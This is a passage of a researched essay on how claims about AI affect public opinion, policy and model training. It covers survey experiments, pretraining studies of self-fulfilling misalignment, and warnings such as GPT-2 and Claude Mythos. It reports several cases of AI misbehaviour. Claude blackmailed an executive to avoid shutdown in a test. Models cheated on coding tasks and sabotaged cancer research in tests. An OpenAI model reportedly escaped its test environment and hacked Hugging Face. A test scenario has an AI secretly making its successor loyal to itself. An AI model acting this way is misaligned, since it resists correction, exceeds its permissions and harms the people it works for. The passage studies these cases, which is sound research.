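True claims also changed what mathematicians did. Noga Alon of Princeton, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped working on them because he sees no point now that AI solves them. When mathematicians like Alon stop, AI's share of new solutions rises even if the models don't improve, which makes the claim that solving these problems is now work for AI more accurate.

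### When a rising score reflects real ability

Some researchers defend benchmarks while acknowledging their faults. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Max Welling calls solid benchmarking the key to "keeping us honest", but asks for better measures than the ones academics tend to use. Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that many researchers looked down on deep learning until it produced striking results on ImageNet, a test they all understood. He thinks the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning without such tests. This complicates Koch and Peterson's history, because the kind of test they blame for crowding out other methods had earlier helped an unpopular method gain acceptance.

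Some tests are also much harder to game than others. A model can please Arena voters with its style, but a proof is either valid or not, and no developer can train a model on the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. The weak point of Bloom's list was that a problem labelled "open" might already have been solved, but one knowledgeable person could correct the label in public. Erdős problems therefore gave better evidence of ability than most benchmarks do, though only in the areas of mathematics Erdős liked.

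Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that several measures of AI ability have risen faster since reasoning models appeared in 2024. It notes that most of these measures cover programming and mathematics, where tasks can be marked automatically and so are natural targets for reinforcement learning. Progress in other skills may therefore not have sped up as much.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has also compared its index of benchmark scores with real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of its index. The result is more believable because Epoch AI had no incentive to publish something that makes its index look like a poor guide to work.

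## Survey experiments on how claims affect public fears and policy views

Share prices and publication counts respond to many things at once, but a survey experiment can isolate the effect of one claim. Researchers recruit a large group of people, randomly choose who reads the claim, and ask everyone the same questions. On average, the two groups will be similar in age, income, politics and everything else, including traits nobody measured. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the claim caused the difference.

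Experimenters usually measure only what people say a few minutes after reading one text. A claim can affect AI policy through public opinion only if people believe it, want different policies because of it, and press officials to act.

### Telling people when AI will take their jobs

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the common assumption that people will demand action on a threat once it seems close. They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected machine learning and robotics to replace people in many jobs, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Each of these groups was given a different date for this "transformative AI", either 2026, 2030 or 2060. The control group got no date. Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's,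 rated their worry about job loss, and said which policies they supported.

In Menon and Zhang's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025), forecasts with shorter timelines generally did not make people more worried. They also did not raise support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy views were the same.

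UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that only the 2060 group was significantly more worried about job loss, perhaps because a distant date seemed more believable. That may be right, but the groups could also differ by chance. If all three forecasts had the same small effect, one group could easily reach significance while the other two did not. The university's article also says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which doesn't fit this result or the paper's abstract.

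### What the null result rules out

A null result means that an effect was too small to distinguish from zero in that experiment, so the effects it rules out depend on how many people took part. With four equal groups, Menon and Zhang would have had about 610 people in each. If half of the control group worried about losing their jobs, the difference between two groups would have a margin of error of about 5.6 percentage points. A result near zero would then rule out a ten-point rise in worry, but not a three-point one. Comparing all 1,830 people who read a forecast with the 610 who didn't would cut the margin to about 4.6 points.

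Menon and Zhang's experiment is therefore good evidence that moving the date from 2060 to 2026 in a short text does not change public opinion much. It is weaker evidence about the effect of publicity as a whole, because it measured only what one more forecast added. ChatGPT had been out for sixteen months by March 2024, and people in the control group had presumably heard many forecasts about AI and jobs.

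The participants also seem to have doubted the early dates, since their own estimates of when job losses would come hardly changed. So the experiment doesn't show what people would want from government if they were convinced that AI would soon take their jobs.

Experiments on other subjects suggest that making a risk feel closer may not be enough to change policy views either. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), people wrote personalised what-if stories with an AI system about science funding and one other topic. The stories made distant risks feel closer by similar amounts on both topics but changed policy attitudes unevenly. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) describes a climate experiment with 1,654 people, some of whom read a letter from an imagined person or child of the future. Those who read a letter were no more likely than those who read a factual report to support climate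 policy or donate to a reforestation charity.

### Warnings of catastrophe

Critics of extinction warnings often argue that the warnings distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant saw five headlines about extinction, five about present harms, five about benefits, or none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across groups.

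In both experiments that used a five-point scale, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31 points, proportionally about half as large, and it was no longer significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, so a few would look significant by chance alone.

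The experiments showed no consistent sign that extinction warnings distract people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who saw extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline result after correction. In the third and largest, they rated it 0.11 points higher. Whatever they had read, people thought present harms were more likely than extinction. This is good evidence about individual worry. But a person can rate every risk highly, while a ministry with a fixed budget or a newspaper with limited front-page space has to choose, so warnings could still crowd out other subjects there.

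Messages about extinction ranked last of six themes in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 1,063 Americans on which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. The survey tested 18 messages, three on each theme. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs ranked first, followed closely by messages about children.

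Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the ranking of the 18 messages is fairly precise. The ranking of themes is less reliable because each theme had only three messages, and one badly received line about an AI therapist pulled down the mental health theme. Among people aged 18 to 24, extinction came fourth of six. Several of the researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI, and they wanted to know what would mobilise people. Their method ranks the messages by appeal, so some theme has to come last however appealing it is. It can't show whether any message changed anyone's mind, so the result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that extinction headlines raise concern somewhat.

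How people respond to a claim may depend on who makes it as well as on its subject. In July and August 2026, the consultancy Engagious ran focus groups in which conservatives and liberals gave moment-by-moment reactions to a script about AI risk. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first version relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The second version replaced the warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and both groups found catastrophic risk much more plausible.

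Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, used new focus groups and had no control group, so the incident may not explain the whole effect. In the first round, participants supported six proposed safety policies, such as government testing and a compulsory off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This fits Menon and Zhang's result. If people already favour a policy, frightening them can't add much support for it.

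Critics also object to describing AI in human terms, because they say phrases such as "how they think" make systems sound more capable than they are. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, in two versions that differed only in such wording. After exclusions, the study had 815 participants, including 97 who instead read articles on the dangers of AI.

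Hou and colleagues compared the versions using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that there is no effect. When they pooled the two technologies, the Bayes factors favoured no effect of human-like wording for 12 of 13 outcomes and were inconclusive for the other. Each reader saw the wording only once, so a gradual effect remains possible.

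The articles on danger gave readers a less favourable view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. The result on testing is doubtful because Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after the reading, and the later ones may simply have drawn more sceptical answers. They also compared these readers' answers with the same readers' earlier ones, not with those of people who read the neutral texts. It was unclear whether the articles made people more afraid of losing control of AI.

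### Messages that changed policy views

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found larger effects on a subject about which people had less settled opinions. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to read a short text on AI and the environment. The positive text described how AI can save energy in buildings, and the negative one how much energy AI uses. Each text was attributed to a scientist for half of its readers and to a journalist for the other half, but the attribution made almost no difference.

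| Outcome | Change after positive text | Change after negative text |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI helps the environment | +20.5 points | −29.4 points |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 (could be chance) | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Preference for an AI thermostat over an ordinary one | +11.2 | +2.3 (could be chance) |
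| Intention to use AI in future | −0.6 (could be chance) | −9.3 |

The belief and regulation questions both used scales from −100 to 100. The control group averaged 8.5 on belief, close to neutral, and 41.7 on regulation, so many people already wanted stricter rules. Support for regulation moved only about a fifth as far as belief did. The evidence for this smaller movement is also weaker than it looks, because Brodeur and colleagues predicted the direction in advance and tested only for change in that direction. A test for change in either direction would have put the negative text's effect on support for regulation just outside the usual threshold for statistical significance. The negative text's effect on subsidies disappeared when the researchers left out the adjustment for participants' characteristics.

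Support for subsidies changed most, probably because the positive text praised AI for saving energy in buildings and the subsidies would pay for that. Menon and Zhang's forecast gave readers no reason to think that retraining or a basic income would work. A warning that AI is dangerous may likewise do little to increase support for a particular safety rule unless it explains how the rule would reduce the danger.

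People who accept a warning may support collective action without changing what they do themselves. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* reports an experiment in which 482 of 993 respondents read that AI tools can erode children's quantitative skills. Compared with the control group, their beliefs shifted by 0.43 standard deviations, from thinking unrestricted AI tools help to thinking they harm. Their demand for the tools didn't change, but their support for restrictions on everybody rose. A parent may keep buying a tool she thinks is harmful because her child's classmates use it, much as a lab may keep racing because its rivals do.

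Golin and Rauh found something similar when they told workers how likely they were to lose their jobs to automation. The workers became more willing to join a union, but no more willing to retrain or change occupation. Most of the effect came from workers whose risk was higher than they had thought, just as share prices react most to claims that investors didn't expect.

Accurate information about AI can also reduce public worry when people start out more frightened than the evidence warrants. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024) found that most respondents in the United States and Germany saw digital technology as a major threat to employment. Respondents randomly assigned to read scientific evidence on automation became less concerned, though their reactions depended on what they already believed.

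### A public talk at Harvard

The largest change in opinion came from a study without random assignment. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes, answered questions and objections from the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it.

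The rise looks smaller on other measures. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. Participants chose among seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. With 89 people, the median is the 45th-ranked answer, so it can jump by 20 points when a few people near the middle move to the next range.

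Kestin and Soares report that, of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. They give a *p*-value below 0.001 and a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 in favor of a model in which 83% of changes go up over one in which changes are equally likely to go either way. The upward movement in that room was therefore very unlikely to be luck, but the statistics don't establish whether people meant their new answers, whether they still held them a week later, or whether other audiences would react the same way.

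The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with that title, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5%. About 180 people came, but only 129 answered the first survey and only 89 could be matched across both. If unconvinced people were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the average rise is too high. People may also have felt they ought to give a higher number after listening to Soares for an hour, although the survey was anonymous.

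Little else could have changed 89 people's minds in an hour, so the event probably caused most of the change in their answers. A control group would help show how much of it came from Soares's arguments. For instance, Kestin and Soares could have randomly sent half the audience to a talk by the same speaker on a different aspect of AI and given both halves the same two surveys.

Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. These groups are small, but the pattern agrees with Golin and Rauh's finding that people respond most to what is new to them. Warnings may therefore affect the public more than specialists, who make many of the decisions about AI research.

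### Officials, researchers and investors

The reactions of officials, researchers and investors matter more to research and safety priorities than those of an average survey respondent, but few experiments have tested them. In the best one, reported in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, Schiff and Schiff (2024) emailed all of the roughly 7,300 American state legislators about AI in late 2021. They randomly varied the message. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information with fact sheets, and the control version only introduced the think tank working with the researchers.

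Schiff and Schiff emailed legislators and recorded whether they clicked on a link or signed up for or attended an online seminar. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports that expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control email and stories raised it by 34%, and the gap between the two is small enough to be chance. So a story can get a legislator's attention about as well as expert information. The experiment doesn't show whether the legislators believed what they read or voted differently, and the emails were about AI's social and economic effects and competition with China, not about what future systems will be able to do.

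Surveys without random assignment can show what officials think, but not why. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) describes a survey of American national security experts that opened on 30 April 2026, just after Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model. Most expected systems close to artificial general intelligence within a few years, and over half put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at or above the level they considered acceptable. Nobody had asked them the same questions before the announcement, so its effect on their answers is unknown. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares surveys from 2022 and 2023, but many things besides claims about AI changed between them. About a fifth of those officials answered "I don't know" to questions about AI's effects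 on inequality and the economy, which suggests that claims could still influence their views.

No published experiment appears to have randomly shown capability claims to AI researchers, lab leaders or investors and then measured what they chose to study, build or fund. Existing experiments on AI researchers test other things. Sarma and colleagues note that researchers' forecasts of AI progress change substantially with the wording of the question, so their stated views are not fixed. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI specialists and members of the public were asked to imagine an AI project whose model had subjective experience, and researchers randomly varied whether they read about safeguards for the project.

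No experiment seems to have exposed people to capability claims repeatedly over weeks or months, as happens in ordinary life. Hou and colleagues call for studies of longer exposure. If each of twenty messages moved opinion by half a percentage point, an experiment the size of Menon and Zhang's would not detect the effect of any one of them, but together they would move opinion by ten points. Repetition could also make people stop listening, as researchers have studied with false alarms about natural disasters.

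## Training experiments on whether writing about AI changes how AI behaves

Developers train language models on text from the internet, including public writing about AI. That writing includes novels about machines that turn on their makers, research papers on how AI might deceive its users, and forecasts of what AI will do next. If models learn from it how an AI behaves, predictions of bad behaviour could help to cause that behaviour. The researcher Alex Turner called this "self-fulfilling misalignment", where misalignment means that a system acts on aims its developers did not intend.

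The idea comes from how developers train chatbots. To predict text well in pretraining, a model has to learn how different characters usually act. In post-training, developers use example conversations and rewards for good answers to teach it to answer as a helpful AI assistant. They can't cover every situation, and in an unfamiliar one the model may do what AI characters typically do in its pretraining text.

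### Models trained on different text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether writing about AI changes how AI behaves by training language models from scratch and changing only the text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from about 550 billion tokens. One model got ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most documents that mention AI. Two more got ordinary text plus about 5.5 billion tokens of artificial documents, roughly 1% of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices. The AI systems behave well in the documents given to one model and badly in those given to the other. Language models wrote these documents as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and film plots.

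To score the models, Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 short scenarios, each with a good and a bad action to choose from. In one, based on a passage from the scenario *AI 2027*, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own goals. The misalignment score is the share of scenarios in which the model picks the bad action. They asked each question in four formats, with the answers in both orders, because small models often favour one position.

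Of the scenarios, 2,671 came from articles, and the artificial text contained about 2,800 matching documents of each kind for each one. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they test whether an effect spreads beyond the situations in the artificial text. The table also includes versions of the models that got the documents only late in training.

| Text about AI in the training data | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios | Article scenarios after post-training |
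|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Well-behaved AI added in a short final stage | 1% | 1% | 15% |
| Badly behaved AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Badly behaved AI added in the last tenth | 67% | 60% | 45% |
| Badly behaved AI added in a short final stage | 74% | 68% | 46% |

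Adding positive text about AI cut bad choices from 45% to 9% on the article scenarios. The drop from 40% to 6% on the textbook scenarios is more impressive because the model had no matching documents to learn the answers from. Post-training narrowed the gap between this model and the ordinary one to 22 percentage points.

The harm from negative text is less clear. The rise in bad choices from 45% to 51% is small, and nothing similar happened on the textbook scenarios. Tice and colleagues had the resources to train each model only once, so they don't know how much two models trained on identical data would differ by chance. Random guessing would give 50%, so both figures may mean that a small model was mostly guessing. When the negative text was added late in training, though, less than a tenth as much of it raised bad choices to 67% or 74%.

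After post-training, however, the model that had negative text throughout chose badly less often than the ordinary one, at 27% against 35%. Tice and colleagues suggest that developers can more easily train a model out of bad conduct it has already learned to recognise. If so, warnings that AI will behave badly could make the models trained on them slightly less likely to do so. The models that got negative text late still chose badly about ten percentage points more often than the ordinary one. Everyday writing about AI appears throughout a model's training data, so the result for text added throughout is probably the better guide to its effect.

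### Larger models and fuller training

Choosing between two written options is easier than behaving well over a long task, and these small models could not act as agents. They also had none of the reinforcement learning on reasoning problems that frontier labs now use. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* partly addresses these limits with a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's earlier reasoning models. Researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' positive documents, another on the same number of tokens from the negative documents, and a third on neither. All three then went through reasoning training without any safety training.

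On the two-option scenarios, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. In chat tests, the copies trained on either kind of document behaved as well as the untouched copy or better. In tests where the model acted as an agent, such as coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating, the three copies did about equally well on average. The copy trained on documents about badly behaved AI did best on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. OpenAI's researchers could not fully explain this, but they suspect that documents about misalignment, of either kind, make the subject more prominent in the model and so make good conduct easier to learn.

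In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) measured how easily later training overrides the effect of earlier documents. They invented a dispatcher job in which a model chooses crews for trading ships and can either follow a charter of rules or maximise profit. They trained a large model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, and then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 164 of the examples to favour profit over the charter cut this to 13%, although the model still recited and endorsed the charter in conversation.

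Training documents have more influence on questions that later training leaves open. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on which documents they had trained on beforehand.

### Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes a 2025 test in which Claude controlled an email account at a fictional company. Claude learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the AI down that afternoon, and it tried to blackmail the executive. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of trials, according to Anthropic's post *Teaching Claude why*. Anthropic said on X in May 2026 that it believed the behaviour came originally from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in Leistner, 2026,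 *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*).

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations in the technical account *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training in other skills might have had bad side effects, or safety training might have left a gap that the model filled from pretraining. They favour the last explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, without the email accounts and other tools that an agent uses.

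Their experiments support this explanation well. More safety training reduced the bad behaviour slightly, which suggests that safety training wasn't the source. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as expected if good conduct depended on the character taught in post-training. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the principles Claude should follow, and on stories about AI characters who act on those principles. This cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In an experiment with a smaller model, the gains from such documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

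In *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Lermen (2026) objected that none of this shows that stories of evil AI caused the blackmail. "Hyperstition" here means that writing about misaligned AI helps bring it about. The most efficient remedy was training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude gives users careful advice on ethical dilemmas. It involved no stories, and it worked as well as 85 million tokens of practice on situations resembling the test.

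In the comments, Lermen offered two other explanations that fit the data. The model might have copied the many stories in which people blackmail each other, or reinforcement learning might have given it a weak drive for power. Enough positive stories could have outweighed either influence. A commenter replied that what caused the blackmail and how best to fix it are separate questions, and that the stories' lasting effect shows that pretraining still matters after post-training.

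The commenter is right about pretraining in general, but Anthropic blamed one kind of text, and the evidence for that is weak. Tice and colleagues lowered the rate of bad choices in their small models from 45% to 31% by removing most text about AI from the training data. But their filter flagged common technical terms such as "neural networks", so it also removed neutral material. Training on extra documents about badly behaved AI did not make OpenAI's model do worse on the blackmail test.

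Fiction also had little effect in Tice and colleagues' experiments. Public-domain stories rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, worked far less well than the documents about specific dilemmas. Researchers could test Anthropic's claim more directly by training copies of one model on extra stories about either AI or human blackmailers, then comparing how often each copy blackmails someone.

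Lermen also finds the theory suspiciously convenient for an AI company, because it shifts blame to people who write about the dangers. Kutasov and colleagues in fact blame a gap in their own company's training. But the sentence that large accounts on X shared mentions only internet text, and many readers took it to mean that warnings cause the danger.

### One more text among billions

The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* replies to readers who feared that the group's scenario, *AI 2027*, would teach AI to misbehave. Written when Claude 4 was current, it argues that post-training shapes conduct much more than pretraining does, since Claude mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be and not like the Terminator. It also discusses an experiment in which Claude cheated more on tasks after training on fake documents about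 Claude cheating. Simple post-training removed most of the effect.

Its practical arguments were that any single text is "a drop in the ocean" and that developers could leave stories of misaligned AI out of the training data if they proved harmful.

Tice and colleagues' results support the point that a single text has little effect. Adding 5.5 billion tokens of negative text throughout training raised bad choices by six points. A scenario of 50,000 tokens is one part in 110,000 of that, and one part in 10,000 of the half-billion tokens that did more harm late in training. If effects are roughly proportional to length, nobody could detect the scenario's own contribution. A famous text has more influence than its length suggests because people quote, summarise and argue with it, but even a thousand texts as long as the scenario would make up less than 1% of the 5.5 billion tokens. The AI Futures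 Project allows for one exception in a footnote, where it says an AI might identify itself with the AI in its scenario if the story proved eerily accurate.

Filtering is a weaker remedy than the group's reply implies. It cut bad choices by 14 points before post-training but only 4 points afterwards. Lermen adds that a model with internet access would soon find out what its developers had left out. The group also suggested training a model on a million stories of AI behaving well, and this idea has held up better. Positive text cut bad choices by 22 points after post-training, though it lowered scores on tests of general ability by two to four points on average.

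The blackmail test is evidence against the group's claim about post-training. Claude 4, its main example, behaved well in chat but badly as an agent, where post-training had given it little guidance. Results from OpenAI and from Baines and colleagues suggest the group is right about situations that post-training covers.

### Text about capability

All of these experiments varied text about how AI systems behave, not claims about what they can do, so they don't show whether a capability claim can come true by entering a model's training data. Training a model on text that says AI can prove hard theorems doesn't teach it to prove them, but it might change how the model approaches the task. GPT-5.2 made little progress on Erdős's problems when Barreto and Price told it the problems were unsolved. A model trained on thousands of articles saying that AI can't do original mathematics might likewise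 give up early, and one trained on exaggerated claims about AI's abilities might report proofs it doesn't have.

Claims about AI capability could also affect how models behave. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thinks self-fulfilling misalignment may become far worse when models start to see themselves as superhuman AI, because what they have learned about such systems is much darker (reported in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, 2026).

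Researchers could test both possibilities by training copies of one pretrained model on different documents of the same length and style. Four copies would each get one set of documents, presenting AI as either about to outdo human scientists or unable to do original work, and as either well or badly behaved. A fifth copy would get unrelated text. After full post-training, the researchers would measure how many new problems each copy solves, how soon it gives up, how accurately it predicts its own success, and how it behaves as an agent.

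If models solved more problems after training on documents about powerful AI, regardless of how the AI in the documents behaved, capability claims would be partly self-fulfilling in the models trained on them. If documents showing bad conduct did more harm when the AI in them was powerful, that would support Hubinger's concern. The researchers would need to repeat each training run several times to rule out chance. Tice and colleagues estimate that training one of their models from scratch costs about $35,000, and adding the documents late in training avoids most of that. But their models were too small to work as agents, so at least part of the experiment would need a model as large as the one OpenAI used.

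## Public warnings that changed safety priorities

When a warning is issued outside an experiment, officials, customers, rivals and investors hear it at about the same time, so there is no unwarned group to compare them with. A warning is usefully self-defeating if it leads people to take precautions that make the harm less likely.

### Early warnings about superhuman AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute that Soares now runs, has warned since the early 2000s that superhuman AI could destroy humanity. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman credited him with getting many people interested in artificial general intelligence, helping DeepMind raise money when few investors took the idea seriously, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

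The remark suited Altman, since it made a leading critic of his company partly responsible for the company's existence, but it has some truth. DeepMind's founders met the investor Peter Thiel through a 2010 conference run by Yudkowsky's institute, and Thiel became one of their first backers. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) recounts that fear of extinction was part of the case for founding OpenAI as a competitor a year later. OpenAI's founders reasoned that if somebody was going to build dangerous AI, careful people should build it first.

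Neural networks had begun to win image-recognition contests in 2012, and large technology companies were already hiring the people who built them. These companies would have funded much of this research without any warnings about extinction. The warnings probably had more influence on who founded the leading labs, and how early, than on whether anyone built powerful AI. They also gave those founders a reason to hire safety researchers, which was a benefit.

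### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text in fairly convincing prose. It published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By then many news stories had described GPT-2 as too dangerous to release.

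OpenAI's delay in releasing the full-sized GPT-2 probably prevented little misuse. In August 2019, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing power. If the delay had been holding misuse back, misuse should have surged once anyone could download the original, but no surge became apparent. OpenAI seems to have overestimated the model's danger, though the delay gave researchers nine months to study ways of detecting machine-written text.

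GPT-2 had a longer-lasting effect on how OpenAI released its models. The company never published the weights of GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, and instead sold access to it, citing both safety and the need for revenue. Since then, labs have often had both safety and commercial reasons for the same decision, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which they are acting on.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release it to the public. *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) reports the company's claim that the model showed AI could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker into a system. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

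Anthropic instead gave the model to companies and organisations that could repair the flaws, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners included Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It hoped they would fix the worst flaws before attackers had a model of similar ability.

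Within days, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs to an urgent meeting about the risk. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, later played down the urgency, saying the bankers were already in town. On 16 April Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said Anthropic might have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open".

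Some security specialists were unimpressed. A week after the announcement, American Banker's *Experts throw cold water on Anthropic's new AI model* reported that Alex Stamos of the AI safety start-up Corridor had dismissed Anthropic's framing as a "marketing schtick". Ramez Naam, who later compared benchmark scores with the work AI does inside companies, called Mythos a relatively normal release that was "not bending the curve".

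The security company Aisle tested the claim by giving the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased to small, cheap models that anyone can download. These models "recovered much of the same analysis", which shows that understanding the flaws did not require Anthropic's model. The test is weaker evidence about finding them, because recognising a flaw that someone has already pointed out is easier than discovering it in a large program. Aisle's founder concluded that the advantage in AI security lies in "the system, not the model", but Aisle builds such systems and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

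Mark McCreary, who is responsible for AI and information security at the law firm Fox Rothschild, cited a result that supports Anthropic. Mythos was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. He called this a phase shift, but he also told Kutler and Weldon that earlier models were already finding significant vulnerabilities and that Mythos did it faster and with less help. McCreary and Naam both describe Mythos as better than earlier models at something those models could already do, but they disagree about how much the improvement matters.

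Banks said they would spend more on security. Goldman Sachs's chief executive, David Solomon, told analysts that the bank was "accelerating our investment", and the head of UBS said the problem would need a lot of money and people. S&P Global (2026) reported that the Dutch bank ING was trying to shorten the time between discovering a flaw and fixing it. The executives were describing plans just after investors had asked them about a frightening news story, and their statements don't show how much of the spending was new.

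Several bankers denied that much had changed. BNY Mellon's chief executive called Mythos an "entirely predictable evolution of the technology", and JPMorgan's finance chief described it as part of a continuum his bank had long been dealing with. If they were right, banks would have made many of the same improvements anyway, and the warning led banks to make them sooner and gave security departments a better argument for their budgets.

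In early June the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a more constrained version of Mythos 5. The directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and to comply the company had to switch off both models for all its customers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, subject to conditions he had negotiated with the company, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

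The April warning probably made the directive more likely, since officials cited national security and had spent two months hearing how dangerous such models could be. It also affected a competitor, OpenAI, which needed clearance before it could offer a "limited preview" of GPT-5.6 Sol. Altman said this wasn't quite the process his company thought best.

### Whether the Mythos warning prevented attacks

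Anthropic warned that attackers would soon be able to find and exploit flaws much faster than defenders could fix them. Whether the warning helped prevent this depends on how much it sped up fixes and how long defenders had before attackers got comparable tools.

A public warning helps defenders less when attackers soon get an equivalent model. Suppose organisations normally repair 10% of their remaining serious flaws each month, and a warning raises this to 20%. If attackers get an equivalent model after six months, 26% of the flaws are still open, compared with 53% without the warning. If they get one after two months, the figures are 64% and 81%.

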